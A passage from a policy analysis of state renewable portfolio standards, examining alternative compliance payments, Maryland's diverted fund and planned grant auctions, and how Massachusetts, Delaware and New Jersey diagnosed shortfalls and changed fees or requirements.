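| Heating and cooling in Baltimore City schools, including a study | $10 million | 4% |
| Battery grants for homes and businesses | $2 million | 1% |

Only the money in the first row can fund generation, and battery projects can win some of it too. The money in the second row lowers the surcharge that customers already pay for the efficiency programme. It won't make the programme larger, and legislators cut the programme's annual target from 2.5% to 1.75% in the same year. The Maryland General Assembly's *Utility RELIEF (Reducing Energy Load Inflation for Everyday Families) Act* provides for $100 million in credits on residential bills, in equal monthly amounts through 2027, to offset the surcharge.

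A much larger sum left the fund. Inside Climate News' *Maryland Passes Energy Bill That Delivers Short-Term Relief* (2026) reports that the governor's administration drew more than $700 million from it to help close a $1.5 billion budget shortfall and to pay for $100 million in utility rebates. The state used the fund this way for the second year running. The $700 million includes allowance income as well as compliance payments, and the article doesn't separate them. The fund seems to have taken in about that much in all of fiscal 2025, which suggests a lot of money had been sitting unspent.

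The fund's statute bars the state from spending its balances on the general obligations of government. But legislators can set aside their own rules, and the 2026 allocations begin by overriding any other provision of law. The statute also still assigns investment earnings to the fund, but the energy administration reports that a change in law now sends interest to the state's General Fund.

Environmental groups asked legislators in 2026 for a law against further withdrawals, but legislators did not pass one. An earlier bill in the Maryland General Assembly would have diverted certain compliance fees into an escrow account before they reached the fund. Legislators would find it harder to take money unnoticed from a single-purpose escrow account, though they could still vote to empty it.

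### How the auctions will work

The 2026 act sets aside $100 million of alternative compliance payments in each of fiscal years 2027 and 2028 for grants to renewable projects in Maryland. Under the act, the energy administration will run one auction in 2027 and another in 2028, in consultation with the Public Service Commission.

1. The administration works out a capacity target, which is the smaller of two amounts. One is the generation needed to meet the RPS that year, less what the state has already procured. The other is what the available money can buy.
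2. Developers qualify by proving their finances, posting a bond and showing that they can finance and complete the project. They must also give the administration evidence that the project needs the grant in order to go ahead. The administration keeps this evidence confidential.
3. Each bidder states how many megawatts it will build and the price per megawatt it wants from the auction.
4. The administration ranks the bids by cost per megawatt and awards grants from the cheapest upwards until it reaches the target. Renewable plants, and batteries planned beside them, have priority over stand-alone batteries. The administration may reject any or all bids under standards it adopts.
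5. Winners get delivery deadlines with milestones. The administration can extend them for permitting or grid-connection delays, and must have a way to recover money from developers who miss them.
6. Within 90 days of signing all the grants, the administration publishes the winners' names and megawatts. By July 1 of each year it reports to legislators on the preceding auction, including the cost per megawatt and the number of credits it expects the projects to create.

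If money is left over, the administration can carry it into the next auction or buy more megawatts. Otherwise it stays in the fund for any authorised use of compliance payments, including customer refunds.

The budget will almost certainly determine the target. Covering the 11.6 million missing credits would take about 6,800 megawatts of solar, each producing 1,700 MWh, and $100 million would provide less than $15,000 per megawatt. Filling a project's whole $35 per MWh gap would take about $652,000 per megawatt. Bidders can ask for less if they also expect to sell credits, which customers somewhere still pay for. If they expect $20 per MWh from credits, the gap falls to $15, the grant falls to about $279,000 per megawatt, and $100 million supports roughly 358 megawatts.

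*Every Single Thing in Maryland's Utility RELIEF Act of 2026* (DeMarco, 2026), an advocate's guide to the law, describes the aim as getting the most new renewable generation in Maryland at the lowest cost. Ranking bids by cost per megawatt doesn't quite do that. Suppose a solar developer bids $200,000 per megawatt and a wind developer bids $260,000. If the wind farm generates 2,600 MWh a year per megawatt and the solar farm 1,700, the wind farm costs $100 per annual MWh and the solar farm about $118, but the solar farm wins because its bid per megawatt is lower. The law lets the administration request any information it needs, so it could ask bidders for expected output, but the ranking rule would stay the same.

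The requirement to prove need is the best feature of the design, because it directly addresses the problem with the rebates, but it is also the hardest to enforce. Every developer has a reason to say that its project depends on the grant, and outsiders can't check the administration's judgement because the evidence is confidential. The expiring federal investment credit may help the administration sort bidders, because a project that started too late to qualify can more plausibly claim to need the money. Such a project will also have a wider funding gap, so the same budget will support fewer megawatts.

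The auction rules do not require winners to sell their credits to Maryland suppliers. A solar farm that Maryland helped build could sell its credits in Pennsylvania if the price there were higher, and Maryland's compliance record would not improve. The administration can add conditions that it considers in the public interest, so it could close this gap before the first auction.

### Delaware, Massachusetts and Illinois

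Delaware sends 30% of its compliance payments to heating assistance until July 2028. With a $25 fee, that leaves $17.50 from each payment. Even if the state spent all of that on renewable power, it could replace only half of the missing credits at $35 each. The heating money may well do more immediate good for the households that get it, but it doesn't replace renewable generation.

Massachusetts suppliers pay into a separate account at the Clean Energy Center. Maryland also accounts for some payments separately, but within a large state fund that has many claims on it. Massachusetts payments also have more buying power, because the state's Class I credits trade close to the fee and a payment is worth about one credit. In a year of shortage, though, suppliers have already bought nearly all the credits on offer, so the centre would have to fund new projects to add any renewable supply.

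Illinois once required competitive retailers to meet at least half of their obligation by payment. A retailer that owed 100,000 credits had to pay the fee on 50,000 of them even if credits were cheap. Because the retailer had no choice about that half, the payment stopped being a price ceiling and worked more like a tax.

If retailers must pay the fee for half of their obligation even when credits cost less, the state can buy more than one credit with each payment. With a $20 fee and $5 credits, it can buy four. A public buyer could also sign the long contracts that retailers with uncertain sales tend to avoid. But half of the mandate then depends on whoever controls the fund. If officials can't spend the money, or legislators move it elsewhere, that half produces nothing, and retailers have no incentive to make up the difference.

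### Whether to refund customers

Customers bear most of the cost of the payments. Maryland's $362 million for 2024 was about $6.56 per MWh sold, or $47 a year for a household that uses 600 kilowatt-hours a month. Supporters of refunds can point out that this household paid for renewable power and didn't get it. The fund would replace only part of the missing generation, years later, and until then the state could use the money to close budget gaps. A refund reaches customers quickly and, like the price ceiling, protects them from high costs.

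If households use about half of Maryland's electricity, however, a $100 million refund gives the same household only about $26. The refund clause covers residential customers but not businesses, which also bear the cost of the payments.

The main argument against refunds is that they replace none of the missing electricity, so a fund that replaces 79% of it, or even 50%, does better. Spending on efficiency may also save customers more than a refund gives them. DeMarco estimates that EmPOWER returns $2.21 in benefits for each dollar spent, so an extra $100 million would yield about $221 million if new projects did as well as past ones. But this is an advocate's figure and an average, and the next project is usually less productive than the best earlier ones. The savings also take years to arrive, so they do little to help someone with an unpaid bill.

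How the state pays the refund also affects the credit market. If it returned 60% of each supplier's own payment, a $27.50 fee would cost that supplier only $11, and the price ceiling would fall with it. Maryland avoids this by sending refunds through the distribution utilities to all their residential customers, whichever supplier they use, so a supplier that pays the fee instead of buying a credit still loses the full $27.50. Because Maryland's refunds rise with consumption, they slightly lower the price of using more electricity. An equal refund per household would avoid that and would give poorer households, which tend to use less power, a larger share.

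Refunds and budget transfers also give the state a financial reason to let shortfalls continue. If Maryland raised its Tier 1 fee far enough for suppliers to buy all the credits they owe, it would lose up to $319 million a year in payments at 2024 levels. Legislators who had promised that money to households or schools would have to find it somewhere else. Grants for new plants create some of the same dependence, since developers and agencies come to rely on them, but the new plants generate credits, which reduces the shortage.

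## Reading the compliance record: shortage, displacement or a faulty target

Legislators cannot tell from the size of the payments alone whether to raise the fee, wait for new plants or change the requirement. If too few credits existed, a higher fee raises bills that year without producing more credits. If suppliers could have bought credits but paid the fee instead (displacement), a higher fee may change their choice. If the state miscalculated the obligation, it needs to correct the calculation, whatever the fee.

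### Splitting payments into shortage and displacement

A regulator that knows how many credits were available can split a year's payments in two:

payments = (obligation − credits available) + (credits available − credits retired)

The shortage is the obligation minus the available credits, and suppliers could not have avoided it that year. Displacement is the number of available credits that suppliers left unretired while paying the fee instead.

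Massachusetts has published enough data to do this for two standards. For its separate standard covering large hydropower and nuclear plants that were running before 2011, the Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources' *2023 Annual Compliance Report* (2026) gives the obligation and the credits available. For the main standard, the Massachusetts Division of Energy Resources' *Annual RPS Compliance Report for 2004* (2006) gives the credits that suppliers held.

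| | Older clean plants, 2023 | Main standard, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 11,253,674 | 750,954 |
| Credits available | 10,393,858 | 505,827 |
| Shortage | 859,816 | 245,127 |
| Displacement | 293,673 | 20,297 |
| Payments | 1,153,489 | 265,424 |
| Displacement as a share of payments | 25% | 8% |

In 2004, four suppliers held more credits than they needed and banked the surplus, while most of the others paid the fee. In 2023, the standard for older plants had a fee of only $10 and did not allow banking. Owners of the 293,673 unused credits may have asked for more than $10 or sold them for another purpose.

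The split depends on which credits count as available. The 2004 figure covers only credits that Massachusetts suppliers had acquired, so it leaves out any that generators sold in other states or to voluntary buyers of green power. The Division noted that almost all the eligible solar credits went to voluntary buyers that year because those buyers paid more. To detect displacement across state lines, a regulator has to count every credit that met its eligibility rules, whoever retired it.

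### Five checks

Few states publish the number of available credits, so a regulator usually has to infer the cause from other evidence.

1. Separate the tiers. Massachusetts suppliers paid about $189 million for 2023 under nine separate requirements. One for power at peak hours accounted for 46% of that and the Clean Energy Standard for 33%. Class I accounted for 7%.
2. Compare the credit price just before the deadline with the fee. If credits were selling well below the fee, the suppliers that paid probably had problems of their own, such as a missed deadline. A price at the fee fits either a shortage or displacement.
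3. Check whether some suppliers banked credits while others paid.
4. Trace in the credit registry where eligible credits went. Maryland's main tier failed this check when its wind credits went to New Jersey.
5. Ask whether building slowed. Barbose finds that New York and Illinois have missed recent targets but have a large volume of contracted projects in development. Those shortfalls should shrink as the projects open, which would not happen if developers had stopped building.

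| | Too few credits | Displacement | Faulty target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price before the deadline | At the fee | At the fee, or above it in other states | At the fee |
| Banked credits | Few | Often many | Few |
| Where eligible credits went | Suppliers in the state retired them | Other states, other standards or the bank | Suppliers in the state retired them |
| Building | Under way, or stalled | Continues in the region | Cannot close the gap |

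A shortage and a faulty target look the same in the first three rows, so telling them apart requires redoing the calculation behind the obligation.

### Too few credits: the Clean Peak Standard

Massachusetts created its Clean Peak Standard in 2018 to reward clean sources that supply power, or cut demand, in the hours when the grid is under the most strain. Eligible sources include batteries, renewable plants paired with batteries, newer renewable plants, and customers who agree to use less power at those times.

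Suppliers owed 2,313,278 credits for 2023. They retired 387,273 and paid a $45 fee in place of each of another 1,921,079, or 83% of the obligation, for a total of $86.4 million. In 2022 they had paid the fee on 1,393,380. The obligation was growing faster than the supply of credits, even though exemptions had cut it by about 10%.

The Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources describes the programme as under-supplied. Displacement is an unlikely explanation because no neighbouring state has a similar standard that would buy the credits. Most of the batteries the standard was meant to bring in had not been built yet.

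The 83% does not show whether $45 was too low. A developer who decided in 2021 that $45 was enough might still have been waiting for a permit or a grid connection in 2023. If developers had projects in the queue, the state could reasonably wait. Otherwise, the fee was probably too small to cover the cost of a project. Massachusetts has since raised the fee.

The number of credits also depends on the regulator's rules. A Clean Peak credit can represent more or less than one MWh, because the state applies multipliers for season, location, peak hour and the age of the plant. Higher multipliers would have reduced the payments even if no batteries were added.

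### Tiers with very few eligible sellers

Maryland reserves part of its main tier for geothermal heating and cooling systems that entered service after 2022. At least a quarter of that share must come from systems that serve low- and moderate-income households. The Maryland Public Service Commission reports these results for 2024, when the fee was $100.

| | Low- and moderate-income geothermal | Other new geothermal |
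|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 16,886 | 50,728 |
| Credits retired | 276 | 22,874 |
| Share met with credits | 1.6% | 45% |
| Payments | $1.66 million | $2.79 million |

Suppliers paid an average of about $88 for each of the 276 credits, $12 less than the fee. They would have saved money by buying more, so there were probably almost no others for sale.

Maryland geothermal systems of all ages generated 88,669 credits in 2024, more than both requirements combined, but older systems cannot count towards them. The shortage therefore comes mainly from the eligibility rules. It was already easing for the larger group, whose suppliers had retired only 1,032 credits in 2023.

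Maryland's schedule leaves little time for lower-income systems to catch up. Their required share of sales rises from 0.0375% in 2024 to 0.25% in 2028, while the fee falls from $100 to $65. The $1.66 million was under half a percent of the state's payments for 2024, and a low achievement rate in a tier this small is very weak evidence about the mandate as a whole.

Maine had a similar problem with its renewable heat tier, where a credit represents useful heat instead of electricity, for example heat from a wood-fired boiler. Suppliers paid the fee on 74% of their thermal obligation in 2023. They cannot fill this gap with wind farm credits, however many the region has.

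### A faulty target: the second solar carve-out

Massachusetts suppliers paid for 208,174 missing credits in the second solar carve-out for 2022 and 319 for 2023. The Department attributes the drop to a correction it made after the 2022 compliance year because its calculation of the obligation did not match the number of credits solar owners were generating.

Before the correction, the record looked like an ordinary shortage. Suppliers had banked only 5,496 credits for later years, so they had used almost every credit they could get. In 2023 they retired 1,475,854 credits against an obligation of 1,476,224 and banked another 48,694.

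Raising the fee would have been the wrong response. The carve-out is a legacy programme due to end in 2027, and the state has moved its support for new panels elsewhere, so higher credit prices could not have brought in much new supply. They would have raised existing owners' income and customers' costs. At the 2023 fee of $271, payments for 208,174 credits come to about $56 million, a rough measure of what the error cost.

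In the state's older solar carve-out, payments rose instead, from 36,060 credits to 39,453, about 10% of the obligation, as the programme approached its final year. A combined total for the two carve-outs would hide this rise, because the correction in the newer one is much larger than the tightening in the older one.

A target can also mislead because of what it leaves out. Barbose finds that Arizona has far more small-scale solar than its target for such systems required, but the state recorded a shortfall because systems built without a utility incentive did not count.

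### Massachusetts from 2003 to 2007

The early years of the Massachusetts standard are the clearest case of a shortage that new supply ended. The figures come from the Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources' *Annual RPS Compliance Report for 2007* (2008).

| Year | Obligation | Credits from that year's generation | Banked credits brought in | Credits paid for | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
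| 2003 | 498,344 | 304,112 | 255,069 | 181 | under 0.1% |
| 2004 | 750,954 | 444,680 | 61,147 | 265,424 | 35% |
| 2005 | 1,031,449 | 644,849 | 19,531 | 367,858 | 36% |
| 2006 | 1,253,600 | 938,772 | 1,661 | 322,625 | 26% |
| 2007 | 1,529,359 | 1,599,533 | 6,863 | 10,920 | 0.7% |

The shortage began in 2003, when that year's generation covered only 61% of the obligation. Suppliers paid almost no fees at first because the state had let them bank credits from 2002, before the mandate applied. Once they had used those up, they paid the fee on about a third of their obligation. They had only 739 banked credits left at the end of 2005, so there were almost no credits for the payments to displace.

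The Massachusetts Division of Energy Resources' *Annual RPS Compliance Report for 2003* forecast a few years of shortage and called some shortfall normal for a new programme. The Division expected payments to stay fairly low and level if projects under development opened on time. Payments turned out to cover a large share of the obligation, but they stayed roughly level between 2004 and 2006 while the obligation grew by two-thirds. A year after the 2003 report, the Division correctly forecast a similar shortfall for 2005 and an improvement in 2006.

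Credits from current generation increased more than fivefold between 2003 and 2007, and the Department says the mandate sped up development. The fee was $50 in 2003 and higher in every later year. Suppliers paid it in large amounts from 2004 to 2006, so credits must have been valuable to anyone planning to build a plant.

Some of the new supply, however, came from existing plants. Some generators in New York were already running when they began selling into Massachusetts in 2004, and the state also counted output from older plants above their 1995–97 average. Much of the growth came from biomass plants in Maine and New Hampshire, and from wind and landfill gas in New York and Canada. Massachusetts met its target mostly with renewable electricity from elsewhere. Its own plants supplied 36% of the credits in 2004 and 12% in 2007, although their output kept rising.

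### Why some suppliers pay when credits are plentiful

Eight of the 24 suppliers in Massachusetts paid the fee in 2007 even though the market had a surplus of credits. Six of them bought no credits. Four of those six were new to the state, and the other two had very small obligations. The Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources guessed that they did not know the programme well, could not find small enough lots of credits, or decided buying was not worth the effort. It also thought other suppliers might have bought more than they needed. Fourteen suppliers banked credits that year, and two had bought more than the rules let them keep.

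Payments like these are nearly always small, and a higher fee would do little to reduce them. A state could instead make small lots easier to buy, or publish offers shortly before the deadline.

The same pattern is harder to explain on a larger scale. For 2023, suppliers were short 347,089 Class I credits, under 5% of the obligation, and paid $40 for each. They also banked 1,022,752 credits, which together would have covered the whole shortfall with about 675,000 left over.

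Suppliers with surplus credits had reason to keep them, because a banked credit was worth about $38 and the requirement was due to rise by three percentage points a year from 2025. But a supplier with spare credits and one that was short could both have gained from a trade at $39. Either the gain was too small to bother with, or suppliers learned too late how many credits they needed.

Mistakes in the reports can also mislead. The Department's summary table shows 6,448,134 credits used for Class I in 2023, while its text gives 7,208,731. Only the larger number, added to the payments, roughly equals the obligation. The Class II section compares the 2023 obligation with the credits generated in 2022, which makes a tier with enough credits look short. Comparing the sum of credits and payments with the obligation would catch most such errors.

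### Rhode Island and New Hampshire

Rhode Island's suppliers met nearly all their obligations with credits until 2011, when they made alternative compliance payments of $62.13 each in place of 84,405 credits. The state's utilities commission (Rhode Island PUC, 2021) took this as a sign that credits from eligible new plants were scarce and that supplies were tightening throughout the region. That year, suppliers had 79% more credits from older plants than the state's tier for existing sources required, but they could not use the surplus to fill the gap in the tier for new plants.

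Massachusetts figures for the next two years fit a regional shortage that later eased. According to the Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources' *RPS & APS Annual Compliance Report for 2013* (2014), credits from in-state plants rose by nearly 64% in 2013, while total payments fell by 55%, or more than $40 million. But in-state plants provide only part of the Massachusetts supply, so their growth may not explain the whole drop.

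Displacement was a more obvious risk in New Hampshire. Its mandate took effect in 2008, but in 2007 the state's plants were already providing 16% of the credits that Massachusetts suppliers used, mostly from biomass. New Hampshire suppliers therefore had to bid against established buyers for the output of plants in their own state.

Legislators suspected this was happening. The New Hampshire Legislature's *SB148* (2013) called for a committee to study why suppliers might fall short. The committee could propose a credit against suppliers' payments when eligible plants had sold into another state's market, and was also to consider a higher fee for Class III, the tier for existing biomass and landfill-gas plants.

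These two remedies would have had opposite effects. A higher fee would have let New Hampshire suppliers outbid buyers in other states. A credit against payments would have made paying the fee cost suppliers less, so they would have bid less and more of the plants' output would have left the state. If displacement was the cause, the higher fee was the better remedy for the state's compliance record. It would have brought in very little new generation, though, because Class III covers plants that already exist.

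### When a state's shortfall leaves regional output unchanged

In the earlier example with three states and 15 million credits, the region retired the same number of credits whatever fee the lowest-priced state charged, and the fee changed only where the shortfall occurred. A wind farm in Illinois produces the same electricity whether a supplier in Maryland or New Jersey retires its credits.

Similarly, Barbose notes that a state can record a shortfall even when it has plenty of credits overall, because a shortfall means only that at least one supplier retired fewer than it owed. Conversely, some states have met recent targets by using up credits banked in earlier years, so their compliance looks better than it would on current generation alone.

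To find out whether a region is short of credits, a regulator should compare the credits generated across the region with the combined obligations of the states that accept them. If generation keeps rising while one state's compliance payments rise sharply, displacement is likely. If suppliers in several states start paying at once, as seems to have happened in New England around 2011, a regional shortage is more likely.

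Displacement still prevents some projects from being built over several years, because it lowers the regional price. Those projects could be anywhere in the region, and no state's compliance report will list them.

### What the evidence says about building

Economists have tried to measure the effect of renewable mandates by comparing states that adopted them with states that did not, or did so later. Sanya Carley's *State Renewable Energy Electricity Policies* (2009) found that having a mandate did not significantly predict the renewable share of a state's generation, but that total renewable generation increased with each year a mandate had been in force.

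Haitao Yin and Nicholas Powers argued in *Do State Renewable Portfolio Standards Promote In-State Renewable Generation?* (2010) that such comparisons treat weak and strict laws alike. When they measured how strict each law really was, they found a significant positive effect on renewable development within the state. The effect was weaker where suppliers could freely buy credits from elsewhere.

Later studies support the finding that state mandates increase renewable energy, both in the states that adopt them and in others. In *Causal Effects of Renewable Portfolio Standards on Renewable Investments and Generation* (2023), Olivier Deschenes, Christopher Malloy and Gavin McDonald estimated that mandates raised wind capacity by about 44% on average, mostly five or more years after adoption. They found no significant effect on solar. In *External Impacts of Local Energy Policy* (2019), Alex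 Hollingsworth and Ivan Rudik found that a stricter mandate in one state increased wind generation and reduced coal generation in others.

These estimates concern the adoption or strictness of a mandate. None measures how construction changes when a state raises its fee from $25 to $45, and that effect would be hard to measure by comparing states. If Maryland's low fee discourages a wind farm in Illinois, every state that might have bought the farm's credits loses that supply. Construction could then be the same in Maryland and Pennsylvania even if the fee had a large effect.

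A fee change in a large state, such as the Massachusetts cut from $71.57 to $40, could affect a whole region and so avoid that problem. But federal tax credits, interest rates and construction costs also changed in those years, and researchers would have few similar cases for comparison.

Barbose offers two simpler measures without claiming that either proves cause. One is the share of growth in renewable generation since 2000 that mandates required, about 40%. That figure could overstate the mandates' effect because it includes some plants that would have opened anyway, or understate it because developers built some plants ahead of schedule and the early mandates may have helped the industry grow elsewhere.

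The other measure counts new capacity whose buyers have an obligation to meet, or whose credits qualify for a mandate. That comes to about 167 gigawatts since 2000, or 44% of the total, and Barbose treats the underlying shares as upper limits. One slide gives the total as 217 gigawatts, which would make the share 77%. The 44% makes sense if 217 gigawatts is instead the capacity unconnected to mandates, which would make the total 384.

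Regional differences are more informative than the national share. Texas reached its final target in 2008, seven years early, so the requirement did little to cause later growth there. In the Northeast and mid-Atlantic, requirements have grown faster than the regions' own renewable generation, so the requirements are much more likely to have caused some of the building there. Fees also matter most in those regions, because suppliers there rely heavily on buying credits separately from power. Neither the national share nor the regional comparison separates the effect of the fee from that of the requirement.

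## Changing the fee once it is in force

A regulator that knows why suppliers paid the fee must still decide whether changing it would help. States have tied fees to inflation, cut them, raised them, and passed laws that trigger automatic responses when payments are high.

| Approach | Fee | Credit price | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing, Rhode Island | $57.12 in 2007, $86.19 in 2025 | Recently near $40 across the region | Large in 2011, when credits were scarce |
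| Deliberate cut, Massachusetts Class I | $71.57 in 2020, $40 from 2023 | About $40 in 2021, just below $40 since the cut | Under 5% of the obligation in 2023 |
| Increase, Massachusetts Clean Peak | $45 in 2025, $65 in 2026 | Too early to judge | 83% of the obligation in 2023, before the increase |
| Automatic trigger, Delaware | Stays at $25 | Almost $40 in 2024, about $25 by late 2025 | 518,970 credits in 2022–23 |

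### Indexing to inflation

The fee published by the Rhode Island Public Utilities Commission rose 51% in 18 years, or about 2.3% a year. The increases match the formula that the Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources uses for its own indexed fees:

next year's fee = this year's fee × (this year's price index ÷ last year's price index)

The fee therefore follows inflation a year late. Consumer prices in the Northeast rose about 7% in 2022, and Rhode Island's fee rose by the same proportion in 2023, from $75.34 to $80.59.

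Indexing preserves the fee's buying power, and lenders can predict the increases fairly well. But consumer prices have little connection with the gap that credits have to fill. When Massachusetts consulted on its indexed fee in 2019, some commenters pointed out that the fee kept rising while renewable projects were getting cheaper. The rise in Rhode Island's fee has had little effect on credit prices there, because the lower fees in Massachusetts and Connecticut hold them down.

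A fee fixed in dollars slowly loses value to inflation. The $40 Massachusetts fee was worth about 9% less in 2026 than in 2023. By the state's price index, it was then worth about $22.50 in the dollars of the year the original $50 fee was set. MassDEP, the state's environmental regulator, proposed fixing the Clean Energy Standard fee at $35 from 2022 through 2050. With inflation of 2.5% a year, that fee would be worth about $17.50 in 2022 dollars by 2050.

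### The Massachusetts cut

In April 2019, the Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources proposed capping the Class I fee at $70. Some commenters thought even that would send the "wrong message" about greenhouse gases, while others wanted a lower cap, closer to fees elsewhere in the region. The department then set the fee well below the proposed cap, at $60 for 2021, $50 for 2022 and $40 from 2023 (*Response to Comments*, 2020). It said it wanted to protect customers better and to have the same fee as Connecticut, the other large credit market in New England.

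Connecticut had passed its own cut to $40 in May 2018, to take effect in January 2021. The Massachusetts Joint Committee on Telecommunications, Utilities, and Energy contrasted that notice of two years and seven months with the Massachusetts timetable in *Proposed Phase 1 Rule Changes to the Class I and Class II RPS* (2021). It objected that the 2019 draft had not hinted at a phased reduction, and that the final fee was over 40% below the proposed cap. It asked the Department to start with $60 in 2023 and reach $40 in 2025. It also wanted a review in 2024 of whether the fee was high enough for projects without long-term contracts.

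The Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources rejected the delay the next day in its *Submission of final Renewable Energy Portfolio Standard* (2021), citing market conditions and the interests of customers. The Department could not file the final rule for another thirty days, so the $60 fee for 2021 became final about halfway through that year.

Market conditions help explain the decision. In May 2021, the committee put the price of Class I credits at about $40, far below the 2020 fee of $71.57. The cut therefore left prices less room to rise but had little immediate effect on what suppliers paid. Credits have since traded just under $40, which suggests that the lower ceiling has been holding the price down. But the state has also given up any projects that needed more than $40.

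Maryland's low fee drove credits away, but the Massachusetts cut did not, because Connecticut's fee was also $40. If Massachusetts alone had cut its fee to $35, Connecticut's suppliers could have outbid Massachusetts suppliers for credits in any year of shortage.

### What a cut does to owners and lenders

Suppose a wind farm generates 100,000 MWh a year and earns $42 per MWh from wholesale power and $55 from credits. Each year it spends $2 million on running costs and pays its lender $5.5 million. Its income after running costs is $7.7 million, 1.4 times the loan payment. If a new $40 fee cuts the credit price to $40, income falls to $6.2 million, or 1.13 times the payment. The owners then get nothing if the loan bars them from taking profit when the ratio is below 1.3.

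The wind farm keeps running, because it still earns far more than its running costs. Customers save money at once and lose no renewable electricity that year. The cut harms the next project, because its lender has to consider whether the state will cut the fee again. If the lender counts on $25 per credit instead of $40, an identical wind farm can borrow about 24% less. Its owners must put in more of their own money, which usually costs more than a loan.

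Massachusetts solar owners faced a more abrupt loss under the same rules. The Department limited plants in the first solar carve-out to ten years of solar credits, although many owners had expected to earn them until the programme ended in 2023. After that, a plant would earn ordinary Class I credits. The committee calculated that this would replace credits worth about $330 with credits worth about $40, an 88% loss of credit revenue.

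The Department expected the change to save customers about $115 million and judged that the savings outweighed any added uncertainty. Legislators doubted that customers would get all of the savings. Competitive retailers often sell power at a fixed price for several years, so a retailer whose credit costs fell could keep the difference until its contracts ended. The Department postponed the change to January 2022, partly to make the savings more likely to reach customers.

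An announced schedule avoids most of these problems, even when the eventual cut is just as large. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations sets the fee for the second solar carve-out to fall 47%, from $375 in 2014 to $199 in 2029, so a developer who built solar panels in 2015 could include every step of the decline in the loan calculations. The Class I fee fell 44%, but a developer who built a wind farm in 2019 had been told to expect a fee of about $70.

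A limit on the size of each cut gives some of the same protection when the regulator can't predict the right fee. The Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources' *Reduction of the Alternative Compliance Payment (ACP) Rate* (2011) lowered the first solar carve-out's fee from $600 to $550. The rule let the Department cut the fee by at most 10% a year and required it to announce the cut by January 31 and explain it. Under the same limit, the Class I fee could have fallen only to $64.41 in 2021 and could not have reached $40 until 2026, three years later than it did.

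### Raising a fee after years of payments

Under an earlier version of the Code of Massachusetts Regulations, the Clean Peak fee would have stayed at $45 through 2024 and then dropped by $1.54 a year, to $41.92 in 2026. Instead, it stayed at $45 through 2025 and rose to $65 in 2026.

Before raising the fee, the state lowered the requirement. ENGIE Resources' *Clean Peak Standard*, an electricity retailer's page for its customers, lists the original requirements as 7.5% of sales for 2024 and 9% for 2025. The Code of Massachusetts Regulations' *Clean Peak Standard* now lists 4% and 5.5%. Assuming sales at the 2025 level, the change for 2024 reduced the obligation from about 3.4 million credits to 1.8 million, before exemptions. That saved customers up to $71 million in fees owed in place of credits, most of which did not exist.

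The higher fee makes more battery projects worth building, but it can't add many in its first year. Until new projects open, owners of existing ones can earn up to $20 more per credit, and suppliers pay more for the credits they lack. Suppliers have until July 2027 to file their results for 2026, so evidence about new supply won't be available for some time.

The most customers can pay in 2026 rises from $3.15 to $4.55 per MWh sold. The requirement is due to climb from 7% to 25% by 2030, when a $65 fee would allow costs of up to $16.25 per MWh. The Class I maximum for 2026 is $12, based on a 30% requirement and a $40 fee. If batteries aren't installed in large numbers, the state will probably have to revisit the requirement again.

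Announcing a fee increase can also raise payments before the increase takes effect, because suppliers that can bank credits may pay the old fee and save their credits for the following year. A state can discourage this by restricting banking or by raising the fee in smaller steps.

Massachusetts also raised its fee for energy from burning waste, from $11.75 in 2020 to $29.75 in 2021. The legislative committee supported the increase because it would keep existing plants open and because half of the revenue from their certificates goes to recycling programmes. Nobody expected it to lead to new plants. Under the rule, the fee was due to drop back to $11.50 in 2026, but the Department's current table lists $35 for that year. Plant owners and recycling programmes now have reason to oppose a return to the old level.

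### Delaware's automatic trigger

Delaware's law responds to persistent payments without changing the fee. The Delaware Public Service Commission explains that legislators adopted this mechanism in place of an earlier freeze tied to the programme's cost. The Delaware Code sets out how it works for the main tier:

1. The test is whether suppliers made payments for at least 15% of the credits they owed in each of two consecutive years.
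2. If so, the required percentage stays at the previous year's level.
3. It stays there until a year in which payments cover less than 15% of the obligation.
4. The annual increases then resume.

Solar has a separate 15% test, so a freeze in one tier does not stop increases in the other. Under step 4, increases resume from the percentage "specified" for the preceding year, which could mean either the frozen percentage or the one in the original schedule. If it means the one in the original schedule, suppliers would have to make up all the missed increases at once.

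Delmarva Power, Delaware's largest electric utility, paid the fee for 518,970 missing credits in the year to May 2023, apparently for the first time (Delmarva Power 2023). At $25 each, the total was about $13 million. That is above the 15% threshold unless the utility owed more than 3.46 million credits, which would be roughly 30% of all the electricity used in Delaware and well above the required share. Delmarva has paid for three years and added the cost to customers' bills, according to a state official cited in the Cape Gazette.

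Delaware has therefore probably met the conditions for a freeze, but it is unclear whether the state has imposed one. Barbose records Delaware's large shortfalls but does not mention a freeze.

Freezing the requirement does little about the reason utilities pay the fee. Suppose a utility owes 1 million credits at a 22% requirement. It has 700,000 under contract and pays a fee of about $25 on each of the other 300,000 because credits cost $38. If the requirement rises to 23%, it owes about 1,045,000 credits and pays the fee on 345,000. A freeze at 22% saves its customers about $1.1 million, but the utility still pays the fee on 30% of its obligation, so the freeze continues. It ends only if the regional credit price drops to about $25 or the utility signs more contracts.

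A single utility's decisions can also set off the trigger, because Delmarva buys most of the state's credits. The Delaware Code has also included a more cautious test, under which the commission could slow the increases only if payments had met at least 30% of the obligation for three years despite adequate planning. That test takes longer and requires a judgement about planning, but it makes it harder for a utility to cause a freeze by not trying to buy credits. The commission could also speed up the increases if credits stayed cheap for two years.

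### Changing the requirement instead

New Jersey kept its $50 fee and held its 2026 main-tier requirement at 35% instead of raising it to 38%. Suppliers paid the fee for only 298 missing main-tier credits in the 2024 compliance year, when credits averaged $31.76, according to Jackson (2025), in *EY 2025 NJ RPS Compliance Coordination Meeting*. To lower bills through the fee, the state would have had to set it below the market price, and suppliers would then have stopped buying credits, as Maryland's suppliers did.

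At 2024 sales, the freeze removed demand for about 2.1 million credits. The regional price fell by about $10 in the first half of 2025. If suppliers bought all their main-tier credits at the lower price, a $10 fall would save New Jersey's customers about $144 million a year, more than the cost of the credits suppliers no longer had to buy. But Barbose lists the freeze as only one cause of the fall. The state's utility regulator, the Board of Public Utilities, had the freeze on its agenda on May 21, so any earlier fall must have come from traders anticipating the decision or from something else.

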